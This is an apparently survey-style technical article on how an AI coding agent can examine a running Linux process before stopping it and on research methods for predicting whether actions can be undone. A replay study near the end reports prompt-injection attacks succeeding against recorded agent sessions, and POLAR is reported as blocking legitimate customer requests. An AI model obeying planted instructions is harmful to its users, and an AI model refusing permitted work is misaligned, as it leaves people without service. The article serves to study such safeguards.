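Zheng and colleagues tested the attacks but have not yet built or tested ACRFence. It would need a way to identify which effects are irreversible, and the comparing model could misclassify a new payment as a repeat. For resumed workflows, Khan proved that if nothing in a request distinguishes an accidental repeat from a deliberate second attempt, no system can always handle both correctly, even by choosing at random.

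### Why a running process rarely fits these designs

These systems need to be in place before an effect occurs. If an agent finds an unfamiliar billing program that has been running for three hours, the program has probably been calling the payment service directly. The agent can't delay charges that have already gone out or reconstruct a saga log that nobody kept, though the payment service's records may show some of what happened.

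Killing the program can make recovery harder by destroying its idempotency keys. Suppose the program generates a random key for each charge and keeps the key only in memory until the service answers. If the agent kills the program before the service answers, the restarted program creates a new key, and the service can't recognise the retry even though the service supports keys. The program could prevent this by writing each key to disk before sending the request.

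The agent may also not know which compensations exist, or may lack permission to run them. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* treats the traces of a failed operation as evidence of what happened, but not as permission to make changes. For example, finding 300 charges in a log doesn't authorise an agent to refund them.

Even systems built for agents rarely record what they would need to undo outside effects. *Always-On Agents* reports that rollback was the rarest capability among the systems it surveyed, and that rollback of outside effects was rarer still. Planarian, which saves an agent's files and processes together, records compensating actions for remote changes and runs them during a rollback. But *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that this approach assumes that those actions exist and succeed, and that all such systems depend on how the outside service handles an effect after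 receiving it.

The script sweep.py contacts no other person or service, so it leaves no outside effects to undo. A queue worker can be safe to kill if it uses the job's number as its idempotency key, because the number stays in the queue after the worker stops. The agent would have to confirm that the payment service accepts such keys and still has them stored.

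## What can an agent find out about a process before acting on it?

An agent can learn a lot about a running process without disturbing it. Linux gives each process a directory named after its PID, such as /proc/4127. The files in it show how much memory the process uses, which files it has open and how much processor time it has used. Tools such as ps read these files too. The files don't show what the program's data means or whether anyone needs it, so the agent also has to read the program's code, logs and documentation.

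Six questions cover most of what the agent needs to know. The process's identity comes first because the other answers are worthless if they describe the wrong process. If sweep.py has PID 4127, the agent could start with these commands:

| Question | Where to look first | What it shows | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Which process is this exactly? | "ps -o pid,ppid,user,lstart,args -p 4127" | Parent, user, start time and command line | Whether this is the process the user meant |
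| 2. Who started it, and why? | "systemctl status 4127" and "pstree -sp 4127" | Its service or login session, and its surviving ancestors | The purpose of the run |
| 3. Is it progressing? | /proc/4127/stat and /proc/4127/io, read twice | Processor time used and bytes written between the readings | Whether the work is useful |
| 4. What has it not saved? | The program's source code and "ls -l /proc/4127/fd" | How the program saves, and which files it has open | The contents of its memory |
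| 5. What depends on it? | "pgrep -P 4127" and "ss -tnp" | Its children and current network connections | Programs that will need it later |
| 6. What would bring it back? | The service's settings, or the original command, directory and environment | How somebody started it last time | Whether it would start now |

### Which process is this exactly?

For sweep.py, ps prints the command line "python3 sweep.py", the researcher's user name and a start time of nine that morning. Two copies of sweep.py in different project folders could have the same command line, so the agent also needs the working directory, which "readlink /proc/4127/cwd" prints. The link /proc/4127/exe identifies the program file, but for any Python script that is the Python interpreter.

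Searching by name is less reliable. According to *pgrep(1)*, the search command pgrep and its companion pkill, which sends a signal to every match, normally match only the first 15 characters of a process's name. Programs called image-processor-test and image-processor-live therefore both appear as "image-processor". The -f option searches the full command line, but "pgrep -af sweep.py" may also list an editor where the researcher has the script open. Before using pkill, an agent can run pgrep with the same criteria to see which processes would receive the signal.

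A process in a container has one PID inside the container and another on the host machine. The NSpid line in its status file gives both, as *proc_pid_status(5)* describes. On the host, "4127 1" means process 4127 is process 1 in its container. If a user looks up a PID on the host and passes it to an agent inside a container, the number may belong to a different process there, or to none.

### Who started it, and why?

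A supervisor or job scheduler usually has the best record of why a process exists. Besides running "systemctl status", an agent on a Slurm cluster can run "scontrol pidjob 4127" to get the job number, but only on the machine where the process is running. If the process is in a container, /proc/4127/cgroup usually includes the container's ID when the agent reads it from the host.

If no supervisor is responsible for the process, its ancestors may show what started it. A parent shell with a terminal suggests that a person typed the command. But if the original launcher has exited, it will be missing from the chain of ancestors.

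An agent's processes often run under the same account as the researcher's, so the user name doesn't show which of them started a process. The agent can mark everything it starts with an environment variable such as STARTED_BY=agent-17. Child processes normally inherit the variable, and "pgrep --env STARTED_BY=agent-17" finds the processes that have it. A process without it probably belongs to somebody else.

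The environment may also contain a project name or the location of a settings file. According to *PROC(5)* in the Linux Programmer's Manual, null bytes separate the entries in /proc/4127/environ, so the agent has to convert them to line breaks. It should print only the variables' names at first, because the values often include passwords, which would end up in its context and logs.

None of these files records the purpose of a run. A folder called "final_figures" or a deadline in a project's notes may suggest it. Otherwise, the agent has to ask the person who owns the process.

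### Is it progressing?

An agent can measure how much processor time process 4127 is using by reading /proc/4127/stat twice, perhaps a minute apart. Fields 14 and 15 add up to the processor time the process has used so far, in clock ticks, according to *proc_pid_stat(5)*. Most systems count 100 ticks a second. If the sum rises from 2,154,000 to 2,159,900 in a minute, the process used 59 seconds of processor time, or nearly all of one core.

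In /proc/4127/io, wchar counts the bytes that the process has written through ordinary system calls, and write_bytes counts those sent to storage. According to *proc_pid_io(5)*, write_bytes can include data that the process deleted before it reached the disk; cancelled_write_bytes counts those bytes separately. If the process is reading a file, the "pos" line in /proc/4127/fdinfo gives its current position in that file, according to *proc_pid_fdinfo(5)*. A program that reads its input in order and has reached byte 8.2 billion of 10 billion has read 82% of it.

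The process's state helps explain the readings. R means running, S sleeping, D waiting for a disk or similar device, T paused by a signal, and t paused by a debugger. Z means the process has already ended but its parent has not yet collected its exit status. Its memory is gone, so it has nothing left to save.

Processor use alone doesn't show whether a process is holding valuable work. A busy process may be stuck in a loop, while a text editor or a computational notebook can use almost no processor time all day and still hold a person's unsaved session. A process that is waiting for a remote server or a GPU can also look idle. High memory use suggests that a process is holding data, but low memory use doesn't rule it out. At 40 bytes each, the 4,100 results in sweep.py would take up 164 kilobytes as text. Even several times that much would be hard to notice among the megabytes that Python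 itself uses.

A log file that hasn't changed recently doesn't prove that a process is stuck, because Python buffers output that goes to a file. If sweep.py logged a 40-byte line for each setting, an 8-kilobyte buffer would take 18 minutes to fill, and the log file wouldn't change until then.

### What has it not saved?

The source code is the best evidence about sweep.py, and it shows that the script writes nothing to results.csv until the end. Before relying on the code, an agent should compare the script's modification time with the process's start time. If somebody has edited the script since the process started, the agent needs the earlier version, which may be in Git.

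*proc_pid_fd(5)* explains that /proc/4127/fd contains a link for each file the process has open. If results.csv isn't listed, that is weak evidence that sweep.py hasn't saved its results, because a program may open a file only briefly each time it saves. The byte count, wchar, is more informative. If it is still close to zero after six hours, sweep.py can't have saved 4,100 results through ordinary writes. But if sweep.py prints a 40-byte message for each setting, the messages alone will bring wchar to about 164,000. Saving the results would take about the same number of bytes, so the agent can't tell from the total which of the two the process wrote.

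According to *Lifecycle of proc fd files* (2023), the dates on these links show when somebody first looked at the link, not when the process opened or changed the file. The command `stat -L /proc/4127/fd/3` follows the link and gives the dates of the file itself.

To find the newest checkpoint, the agent can list the output folder by date with "ls -lt". Logs often give the folder's location. A log line such as "step 12,000 complete" shows that a training job reached that step, but the job can resume only from a saved checkpoint. The agent has to find that file, work out its age and check that it is complete and readable.

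### Recovering a deleted file that is still open

If somebody deletes a file while a process has it open, Linux adds "(deleted)" to the link in /proc, and the contents remain available through it. Suppose process 5210 is still writing to a deleted log, and "ls -l /proc/5210/fd" shows it as number 7. The agent can recover the log in four steps:

1. Run "stat -L -c '%h %s' /proc/5210/fd/7", which prints the number of names the file still has and its size. Zero names means that the contents will disappear when the last process closes the file.
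2. Choose a destination with enough free space, on a different disk if this one is full.
3. Run "cp /proc/5210/fd/7 /backup/shop.log".
4. Compare the sizes, and copy the file again if the process has written more since.

The copy won't include any output that is still in the process's own buffers.

The first step matters because a file can have several names. In the example in *How should we understand symlinks under `/proc/pid/fd`?* (2019), Linux marked a file as deleted although its contents were still available under a second name. Redirecting the word "testtest" into the link replaced the file's contents, so an agent that copies in the wrong direction would destroy the data it meant to rescue.

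This method is only for regular files. If the link leads to a pipe or a terminal, reading from it can take input that the process was waiting for.

### Asking Redis and PostgreSQL

Some programs report their own unsaved work. In Redis, `redis-cli INFO persistence` prints `rdb_changes_since_last_save`, the number of changes since the last snapshot. Suppose it is 18,000, the last successful save was two hours ago, and `aof_enabled` is 0, meaning Redis is not also logging changes to disk. Forcibly killing Redis would then lose all 18,000 changes. According to Redis' *INFO* page, the figure counts operations, so 18,000 updates to one visitor counter produce the same count as 18,000 new orders.

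The agent should also check that rdb_last_bgsave_status is "ok", since a failed save may have left only an older snapshot. A machine can run several Redis servers, so the agent should compare the process_id from "INFO server" with the PID of the process it might stop or change. Sample output from Valkey, a database derived from Redis, has the same persistence fields.

PostgreSQL lists its connections in a view called pg_stat_activity. This query finds open transactions:

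SELECT pid, usename, client_addr, xact_start, state, backend_xid, query FROM pg_stat_activity WHERE xact_start IS NOT NULL;

A state of "idle in transaction" means a client has begun a transaction but is not running a query. The transaction may still contain hours of uncommitted changes. If sweep.py had been inserting its results in a single transaction since nine o'clock, xact_start would show nine o'clock. The query column contains only the latest statement, so it would not show how many results had been inserted. A value in backend_xid usually means the transaction has changed something.

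PostgreSQL's *The Cumulative Statistics System* describes two ways to misread the view. An ordinary user sees empty values in many columns for other people's sessions, so the query above can leave out a colleague's transaction. PostgreSQL also keeps showing the same activity throughout the reader's own transaction, so a busy session will seem stuck if an agent takes both readings inside one transaction.

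For some long operations, such as building an index or copying data, PostgreSQL has separate views that report progress.

### Decoding the caught-signals mask

The SigCgt line in /proc/4127/status shows which signals the process has handlers for. The kernel writes it as a hexadecimal number in which signal *n* adds 2ⁿ⁻¹. Suppose the line ends in 4002. Each hexadecimal digit represents four binary digits:

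| Hexadecimal digit | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary digits | 0100 | 0000 | 0000 | 0010 |
| Signals, from left to right | 16, 15, 14, 13 | 12, 11, 10, 9 | 8, 7, 6, 5 | 4, 3, 2, 1 |

The ones are in the positions for signals 2 and 15. As a check, 0x4002 is 16,384 + 2, or 2¹⁴ + 2¹. *signal(7)* lists signal 2 as SIGINT and signal 15 as SIGTERM, so the process has handlers for both. Of the two, a plain Python script such as sweep.py would normally handle only SIGINT.

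Real masks often have extra digits on the left. For example, 180004002 adds signals 32 and 33, which the standard C library on most Linux systems uses internally. Recent versions of the kill program can decode a mask, as in `/bin/kill -d 4127`. *kill(1)* recommends the full path because most shells have their own kill command.

A process can have a SIGTERM handler and still save nothing when it is stopped. The handler may only print a message and exit, or it may delete temporary files, including partial results. In a Python project, the agent can search the code for "signal.signal" and read the function passed to that call.

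A process with no SIGTERM handler may still save its work before it ends, because a program can block SIGTERM and collect it through another mechanism, such as signalfd. SIGTERM then appears in SigBlk, the mask of blocked signals, and not in SigCgt. But Red Hat's *How to read bitmask for the signals* notes that a program may block a signal only briefly, so the agent should check SigBlk twice.

SigIgn lists the signals that the process ignores. In the kill manual's example, an interactive shell ignores SIGTERM. An agent that sees one survive SIGTERM might conclude that the shell is stuck and send SIGKILL, which would end a person's session.

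### What depends on it?

The command "pgrep -P 4127" lists the direct children of process 4127, and "pstree -p 4127" also shows their descendants. For a systemd service, "systemctl list-dependencies --reverse" followed by the service's name lists the services configured to depend on it.

The command "ss -tnp" lists network connections with the address at the other end. The agent can see that a computer in the accounts department is connected to a database, but not whether somebody there is in the middle of a payment run.

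Pipes connect programs on the same machine. In /proc/4127/fd, a pipe appears with a number, as in pipe:[88123], and any other process with the same pipe number in its own fd directory has an end of that pipe open. If sweep.py sends its messages to tee through a pipe, the number will appear for both, and the agent can see that killing tee might end sweep.py too.

PostgreSQL's server processes share memory, so if an agent sends SIGKILL to the process behind one connection, PostgreSQL disconnects every client and goes through crash recovery. PostgreSQL's pg_terminate_backend function ends one connection without affecting the others, though that connection's open transaction is still lost.

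These checks show only the present state. A report that runs at midnight may need a service that has no connections at three in the afternoon. The agent can look for scheduled jobs with `crontab -l` and `systemctl list-timers`, but `crontab -l` lists only one user's jobs.

### What would bring it back?

For a systemd service, "systemctl cat" prints the unit files, including the start command and the restart rule. If the rule is "Restart=always" and the agent kills the process directly, systemd will start a new copy and the memory will soon fill again. "docker inspect" shows a container's restart policy.

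If no supervisor manages the process, the agent needs its command line, working directory and environment to restart it. The agent has to record these before it acts, because `/proc/<pid>` disappears when the process exits. The record may contain passwords, so it should go in a file that only the owner can read.

The agent should then look for anything that has changed since the process started. If a software update has replaced the program, the target of the link `/proc/5210/exe` ends in "(deleted)", and a restart will use a different version. The Linux man-pages project's *proc_pid_exe* (2025) explains that the link still opens the running program's file, so the agent can save the old version with `cp /proc/5210/exe old-server`. The copy may still need the old version's libraries to run.

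Settings files modified after the process started are another warning. Some servers can check their settings without restarting, for example with "nginx -t". A successful check doesn't guarantee that the server will start.

The agent can confirm that sweep.py and its inputs are unchanged and that the same command would restart the script, though the rerun would take another six hours.

### Inspections that disturb the process

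Reading the status files in /proc is harmless, but debuggers and tracers pause the process. The debugger gdb stops it until somebody resumes it or detaches. The tracer strace stops it briefly at each system call, which can make some programs many times slower. The command gcore saves a copy of a process's memory without ending it, but the process can't run during the copy. If the process has tens of gigabytes of memory, the pause can last more than a minute, long enough for other programs waiting on it to time out.

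On Linux, an agent can check two fields in `/proc/<pid>/status` before it stops or changes a process. If `TracerPid` is not 0, another program is tracing the process, and a developer may be halfway through investigating a fault. If `CoreDumping` is 1, the kernel is writing the process's memory to a core file, and killing the process could corrupt the file.

For Python programs, "py-spy dump --pid 4127" shows which line is running, which could reveal whether sweep.py is stuck. It normally pauses the process only for a moment. Python 3.14 added sys.remote_exec, which runs a script inside another Python process. If sweep.py were running on that version, an agent could use this function to write the list of results to a file. This goes beyond inspection, and a mistake in the script could damage the list, so the agent should ask the researcher first.

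Using a signal to ask a process for information is dangerous because the signal may kill it. A Java program normally responds to SIGQUIT by printing what each of its threads is doing, but both SIGQUIT and SIGUSR1 end a program that has no handler for them. In the mask of signals that a process catches, SIGQUIT is 0x4 and SIGUSR1, which is signal 10 on most computers, is 0x200. A process with the mask 0x4002 catches neither, so either signal would kill it by default. With the -r option, /bin/kill sends a signal only if the process catches it. The agent still has to know what the handler does, since one program may use SIGUSR1 to report progress and another to shut down.

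### What containers, permissions and remote machines hide

An agent in a container normally sees only the processes in that container. A program outside may be using the same shared folder, but it won't appear in the agent's list of processes with files open there. /proc/net, which lists network connections, also covers only the container's own network.

On an ordinary machine, an agent can usually read the command line and signal masks of a colleague's process but not its open files, environment or byte counts. Some administrators hide other users' processes completely. Linux may restrict debuggers to their own child processes, in which case py-spy needs administrator rights even for sweep.py.

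Missing permission doesn't always produce an error. Linux replaces several values in `/proc/[pid]/stat` with 0 if the reader lacks access, and an agent could mistake these zeros for real measurements. If a command reports no open files or connections, the agent should try it on a process that it knows has some, to check whether the command can report them at all.

A local process may be only a connection to work running on another machine. For example, a user might start a job with "ssh gpu-server python train.py". The local ssh process uses hardly any memory or processor time, while the training job runs on the server. To inspect the job, the agent has to log in to the server. If it kills the ssh process because it looks idle, the job may end, or it may keep running with nobody watching it.

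### The gap between looking and acting

Linux reuses PIDs. On a system that allows 32,768 of them, a software build that starts 100 processes a second can go through them all in about five and a half minutes. An agent may keep a PID in its context for hours, and by then it may belong to a different process. Checking the start time again just before sending a signal catches most such cases, but the process could still end and its PID be reused between the check and the signal.

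A pidfd narrows this gap. It is a handle that a program opens to one particular process. According to *pidfd_send_signal(2)*, if that process has ended, a signal sent through the handle fails with an error and can't reach a new process with the same PID. The agent should use it in this order:

1. Open a pidfd for process 4127.
2. Inspect the process and confirm that it is the right one.
3. Send the signal through the pidfd.

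If another process takes over the PID during the second step, the agent may inspect the wrong process, but its signal will fail. If the agent opened the pidfd only after the inspection, it could get a handle to the new process and kill it. On a Linux kernel mailing list, Horn described a safer version of the killall command that similarly opens each process's /proc directory first, then reads the name through it.

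According to *pidfd_open(2)*, Linux 5.3 added the function for opening a pidfd, which Python provides as os.pidfd_open. The pidfd closes when the program that opened it exits, so an agent that runs each command separately would lose it between commands. The agent should put all three steps in one script.

Newer systems have an alternative that works across separate commands. "getino -p 4127" prints the PID and a second number, and /bin/kill accepts the pair as a target. According to *getino(1)*, the command needs Linux 6.9 or later, and the kernel won't reuse the second number before the machine restarts. *sd_pidfd_get_inode_id(3)* warns that on 32-bit systems, the usual way of reading this number can return a shortened version that may be reused.

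The same problem arises when an agent sends SIGTERM, waits and then sends SIGKILL. If the process ends during the wait, SIGKILL may hit a new process that has been given the same PID. The command `/bin/kill --timeout 300000 KILL --signal TERM 4127` avoids this by using a pidfd for the second signal. It sends SIGKILL after five minutes, and only if the original process still exists.

A pidfd identifies the process but can't stop the data in it from changing. If a customer places an order two seconds after the agent reads Redis's change count, the pidfd is still valid, but stopping Redis could lose the order. The agent can shorten the time between checking and acting by repeating the most important check in the same script that sends the signal, and cancelling if the result has changed.

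## How have researchers tried to predict whether an action can be undone?

Inspecting a process takes time, and the agent has to know which facts to look for. Researchers have tried to find more general methods that predict whether anyone could undo a proposed action. Some learn this from the agent's own experience. In others, people label each tool in advance, or software looks for a way to reverse the action before the agent takes it. Most of the tests used simulated robots, customer-service records or files, not running processes.

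### Learning to return to the start

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Training a robot this way usually requires a person to put everything back after each attempt. In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) had the agent do this itself. One policy (a rule for choosing actions) attempts the task, and a second, the reset policy, tries to return the environment to its starting state.

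The reset policy can also stop the agent before it does something it can't reverse. As it practises, it learns a value *Q*(*s*, *a*), which estimates how well a reset would go if the agent took action *a* in state *s*. If a successful reset earns a reward of 1 and a failed one earns 0, *Q* is the probability of success. The agent may take the action only if

*Q*(*s*, *a*) > *q*

where *q* is a threshold that the researchers choose. Otherwise the reset policy takes over. In a small grid world, raising *q* from 0 to 0.4 reduced the number of manual resets by 78% without lengthening the time needed to solve the task. A simulated robot learned to push a puck to a goal with half as many manual resets as in ordinary training.

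The agent can't learn to avoid a danger until it has met that danger or a similar one. If a puck ends up on the floor, a person can pick it up in a few seconds, but an agent learning which processes it can safely kill would destroy somebody's work each time it learned that a process wasn't safe to kill.

The agent also has to recognise when a reset has succeeded. Eysenbach and colleagues could read the exact state from their simulator, but a real robot would have to rely on its sensors. They remark that the method has succeeded if nobody can distinguish the final state from the starting one. That test is reasonable for a puck, but not for the researcher's script, sweep.py. If an agent kills the script and restarts it, the process list shows "python3 sweep.py" as before. The agent would count this as a successful reset, although the 4,100 results are gone, and would become more confident about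 killing similar processes.

*REVERSAL-BENCH* (Shaik and Venkataraman, 2026) tests how well Leave no Trace and other methods perform as mistakes become harder to reverse. In one simulated task, a force pulls the agent into a trap, and a setting between 0 and 1 controls the trap's size. With the largest trap, nearly every run of the methods that train without outside resets ended with the agent stuck. When the researchers kept the same layout but made the force weak enough to escape, none of these methods' runs ended with the agent stuck.

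Even a small risk adds up over a long session. If the chance of an irreversible mistake is *ε* at each step, the chance of avoiding one for *n* steps is (1 − *ε*)ⁿ. With a risk of one in 1,000 per step, that is about 37% after 1,000 steps and less than 1% after 5,000. The same arithmetic applies to a coding agent that works all day, although killing the wrong process rarely leaves the agent itself stuck.

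In a more realistic simulation, a robot arm moved objects around a table. As the targets got closer to the edge, the share of runs that ended with an object out of reach rose from 10% to 95%. Adding a shelf just below the edge reduced that share to zero, even though objects left the table as often as before. A checkpoint can similarly make a mistake in a running process recoverable, though it doesn't make the mistake less likely.

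### Measuring what an action puts out of reach

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, proposed subtracting a penalty from the agent's reward whenever its actions make other states harder to reach. The penalty compares the current state *s* with a baseline state *b*, such as the state that would exist if the agent had done nothing:

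*d*(*s*; *b*) = (1/|*S*|) Σ max(*R*(*b*; *x*) − *R*(*s*; *x*), 0)

The sum covers every state *x* in the set of possible states *S*. *R*(*s*; *x*) measures how easily the agent could get from *s* to *x*, ignoring the time it takes, on a scale from 0 (impossible) to 1 (certain).

Suppose a process is holding an hour of sensor readings, and there are only four possible states:

1. The readings are in memory.
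2. The readings are in a file.
3. The readings are lost and the process has stopped.
4. The readings are lost and a new process is running.

If the agent does nothing, it can still reach all four. If it kills the process, it can reach only the last two, so the penalty is (1 + 1 + 0 + 0)/4, or 0.5. If it saves the readings to a file first, it can load them again later, and the penalty is zero.

The formula can also account for delay by multiplying *R* by a discount for each step. With a discount of 0.9 an hour, a six-hour rerun of sweep.py would give *R* = 0.9⁶, or about 0.53. The results would then count in the penalty as harder to reach, but not as lost for good.

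An earlier measure depended only on whether the agent could return to the baseline. It gave the same maximum penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred, so an agent that had broken one had no incentive to avoid breaking more.

The choice of baseline also matters. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' grid worlds, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent takes the sushi off the belt to stop the person from eating it, because eating it is irreversible. A coding agent with this baseline would have a reason to stop a colleague from deleting old files. If the baseline is a world in which the agent never acted, an agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from the belt collects the reward and then puts the vase back, because the vase would have broken in that world. Krakovna and colleagues instead compare the current state with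 what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action, and they project both forward to catch delayed effects. Combined with relative reachability, this baseline avoided the unwanted behaviour in their grid worlds.

The method assumes that the agent receives the complete state of its environment. In a grid world, that state covers only a few squares, but the results in sweep.py alone take up 164 kilobytes as text, or about 1.3 million bits, and each combination of bits is a different state. Any practical version would need a much simpler model. If the model records only whether a process is running, killing sweep.py carries no penalty, because the agent can return to "running" by restarting it.

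### Learning from the order of events

Estimating whether an action is reversible normally requires some knowledge of how the environment works. A reinforcement-learning agent starts without that knowledge, as Google Research's *Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning* explains. In *There Is No Turning Back*, Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021) found a way to estimate reversibility by learning from recordings of the agent's behaviour, without rewards or labels.

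Researchers have trained a neural network to predict which of two observations from the same recording came first. An intact glass always comes before the same glass in pieces, so the network learns to give that order a probability near 100%. A door can go from open to closed or from closed to open, so the probability stays near 50%. To judge an action, the network compares the observations from before and after it. If the network gives one order a probability near 100%, the action is probably irreversible.

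Grinsztajn and colleagues used this prediction either to discourage irreversible actions while the agent explores or to block them when it acts. In simple synthetic tasks, the resulting agents never failed and caused no side effects. The method also worked in Sokoban, a puzzle game in which a player who pushes a box into a corner can't get it out.

Hidden state defeats this method because the network's answer depends only on what it observes. Suppose a coding agent has often stopped and restarted small web servers. Its recordings contain this sequence many times:

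1. A Python process is running and using 300 megabytes.
2. No such process is running.
3. A Python process is running and using 300 megabytes.

"Running" comes both before and after "not running", so the network classifies stopping such a process as reversible. If sweep.py also uses 300 megabytes, the agent's observations before and after stopping it are identical to those for the other process. The network's output is therefore the same for both stops, and no threshold can allow one and block the other.

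More recordings of the same kind wouldn't help. Even if one process in ten had held unsaved work, somebody would usually have restarted it, and the recording would show "running" again but not the lost work. The opposite mistake is also possible, because stopping a server would look irreversible if the agent had never restarted one.

Shaik and Venkataraman similarly object that once an object has fallen to the floor and stopped moving, successive observations of it are identical, so their order gives no information about whether the robot can pick it up. A network that compares observations of the object on the table and on the floor might still detect the fall, so the objection applies mainly to judging a state the agent is already in.

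*Learning to Undo* (2025) criticises the 2021 method for comparing only observations that are close together in time and for applying one threshold everywhere. It replaces the network with a running estimate of how often the agent succeeds in returning, and adds a way to roll back. In Shaik and Venkataraman's tests, the agent still became trapped more often as the trap grew. If an agent counts a restarted process as a return, an estimate based on past returns has the same weakness as Leave no Trace.

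### Declaring reversibility in advance

The five-level scheme that Waghmare and Sufi propose, called Reversibility Classes, relies on people to record what each tool does and how anyone could undo it:

| Class | What recovery requires | Suggested rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | Nothing, because the action changes nothing | Act |
| R1 | Exact restoration from a record the agent can already write back | Act, then notify the user |
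| R2 | A known compensating action at a bounded cost | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance |
| R3 | Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
| R4 | Recovery is impossible | Act only with explicit authorisation |

R3 also covers changes to whether a service is available, so stopping a service would normally belong there even if restarting it were easy.

Each tool starts with a class based on the broadest effect it could have. Rules can then lower the class for particular arguments. For example, "kill -0 4127" only checks whether the process exists and sends no signal, so a rule could place it in R0. Waghmare and Sufi recommend that such a rule describe a narrow, known form of the command, since a command can be dangerous without containing a dangerous word. A database command that begins with SELECT, for instance, normally reads data, but it can call a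 function that changes something. Calls that the software does not recognise go into R4.

An organisation can lower an action's class to R1 if its own system makes a backup first, which Waghmare and Sufi call a capture. The organisation must declare what the system will save, how to restore it and how long to keep it. The system must confirm the capture before the action goes ahead. If the capture fails, the action returns to its original class. In four tests of file edits with no capture available, the software classed the edit as R4 and the agent did not make it. The classifier does not make the backup or check that it is complete, so an empty backup file could pass if the surrounding system reported success.

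Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI models to outside tools. They put 333 in R0, 31 in R1, 18 in R2, and 115 in R4.

### How well do the labels agree?

MCP lets a tool's developer attach hints, such as whether the tool only reads data or can destroy it. Waghmare and Sufi converted these hints into their classes and compared the results with the registry's classes for 481 tools. The two differed for 118 tools, about a quarter. One reason is that developers can't use the hints to mark an action as compensable, so all 13 comparable R2 tools differed. Ten tools that the registry placed in R4 had read-only hints.

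Using the hints instead of the registry's labels would have changed whether the software asked for approval for 61 tools. Of these, 20 would have run without approval instead of being held back, and 41 would have required approval instead of running freely. These differences are not necessarily errors in the hints, because the registry's labels are drafts.

Sufi also reviewed 150 tools with help from an AI model and rated 148 of them. Of these ratings, 75 matched the registry's, 67 were higher and six were lower. The sample included every R1 and R2 tool, where agreement was poor, so overall agreement was lower than it would be in a random sample. Weighting each class by its size would raise agreement to about 74%.

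The R1 result matters most because the scheme lets an agent take R1 actions without asking. Sufi agreed with only one of the registry's 31 R1 labels and rated the other 30 as harder to undo. This check was not independent, since Sufi co-wrote the scheme and approved most of the AI's suggestions in batches. Still, even people who share a definition of "restorable" may disagree about which tools meet it, often because they make different assumptions about who could undo the change or who might already have seen it.

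### Testing whether the undo works

Waghmare and Sufi also tried out the recovery steps on small artificial examples. In several of the cases already described, the undo restored the starting state and erased somebody else's later work. Other attempts failed for more technical reasons:

| Action | Attempted undo | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Make an ordinary Git commit | Git's soft reset | Restored everything they measured |
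| Make a commit that completes a merge | Git's soft reset | Restored the files, but lost Git's record that a merge was in progress |
| Unstage a file that has newer edits | Stage it again | Staged the newer version instead of the original one |
| Create a table with automatic numbering in SQLite | Delete the table | Left behind an internal table |
| Update a row in SQLite | Send a ROLLBACK command | No effect, because the tool had already committed the change |
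| Update a row in SQLite after saving its old value | Restore the value if nobody has changed the row since | Worked, and left later changes alone |

The merge result contradicts the registry's R1 label for committing in Git, at least for the undo it describes. The last row shows how a capture can make an action reversible even though the registry classes it as irreversible.

The browser tests most closely resemble stopping a process, since an unsaved draft exists only in memory. After a full restart of Chromium or Firefox with the same user profile, the text in a plain text box came back only if the page had saved it to local storage. The registry classifies closing a browser as R3 whatever the page does.

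Waghmare and Sufi also tested 738 combinations of rules and arguments, and the software chose the expected class every time. But the expected classes came from the software's own rules, so the test shows that it follows those rules, not that they are right.

### Replaying recorded sessions

A label is useful only if it leads an agent to stop at the right moments. To test whether labels do this, Waghmare and Sufi took 2,158 recorded sessions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early 2025 model, and worked out where different rules would have paused it. Some sessions contained hidden malicious instructions. These attacks succeeded in 47 sessions, and the researchers could identify the action responsible in 29 of them.

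| Rule | Attack actions paused, out of 29 | Approval requests in 1,209 ordinary sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Ask before severe actions | 9 | 1,087 |
| Ask before any action that changes something | 18 | 1,895 |
| Reversibility Classes with a session guard | 29 | 1,904 |

The session guard records whether the agent has read any data. If it has, the guard classifies as R4 any later call that could send data to an unapproved destination. The guard covered 11 additional attack actions only because it treated a visit to a web page as a possible way to leak data. When Waghmare and Sufi treated web visits as ordinary reading, coverage fell back to 18.

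The guard therefore caught more attacks with only nine more approval requests, but the improvement came from detecting possible leaks, so it provides little evidence about destructive actions such as killing a process. The replay also can't show whether a user would have refused a request or what the agent would have done next. People who have to approve many harmless actions may stop reading the requests.

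### Searching for a way back

Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, look for an inverse action at the moment an agent proposes a change. They start with a list, written by hand for each type of work, of which tools can reverse which others. POLAR compares the proposed action with this list and with the current data, then gives each step a score:

| What the list contains | Score |
|---|---|
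| An exact inverse | *w* |
| An inverse that works only under a stated condition | *w* if the condition holds, otherwise 0 |
| A compensating action | *w* × (1 − loss) |
| An irreversible or outside effect | 0 |

The list's author sets *w*, a number up to 1 that expresses confidence in the entry, and the loss, which might represent a cancellation fee. If *w* is 0.9 and the loss is 0.1, the score is 0.81. A plan with several steps gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and POLAR blocks anything below 0.80. A plan with two steps that score 0.99 and 0.81 would pass, but adding an e-mail with a score of 0 would block it.

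Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. The average task score improved in eight of the 18 combinations of model and business. On airline tasks, Qwen3-8B's score rose from 0.351 to 0.462, and three other models improved by similar or larger amounts. The two strongest models did worse. On shop tasks, gpt-oss-120B's score fell from 0.455 to 0.213, possibly because POLAR blocked legitimate requests for returns and exchanges.

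The airline gains may have little to do with finding inverses. In one test, Kang and colleagues let POLAR use only exact inverses. The airline list contained none, so POLAR blocked almost every change. Qwen3-8B's score still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version in the same set of tests. Blocking almost every change therefore worked about as well as searching for inverses. POLAR also never carries out the inverses it finds, so nobody knows how many would have worked.

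Zhai and colleagues instead use reversibility to decide how much work to undo when a user changes the request partway through. They classify actions as reversible, compensable, irreversible or "idempotent", by which they mean actions that change nothing, such as reading a file. When a new instruction arrives, their method finds the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with it and rolls back to just before that action. Going back further would throw away useful work, while stopping later would leave the conflict in place.

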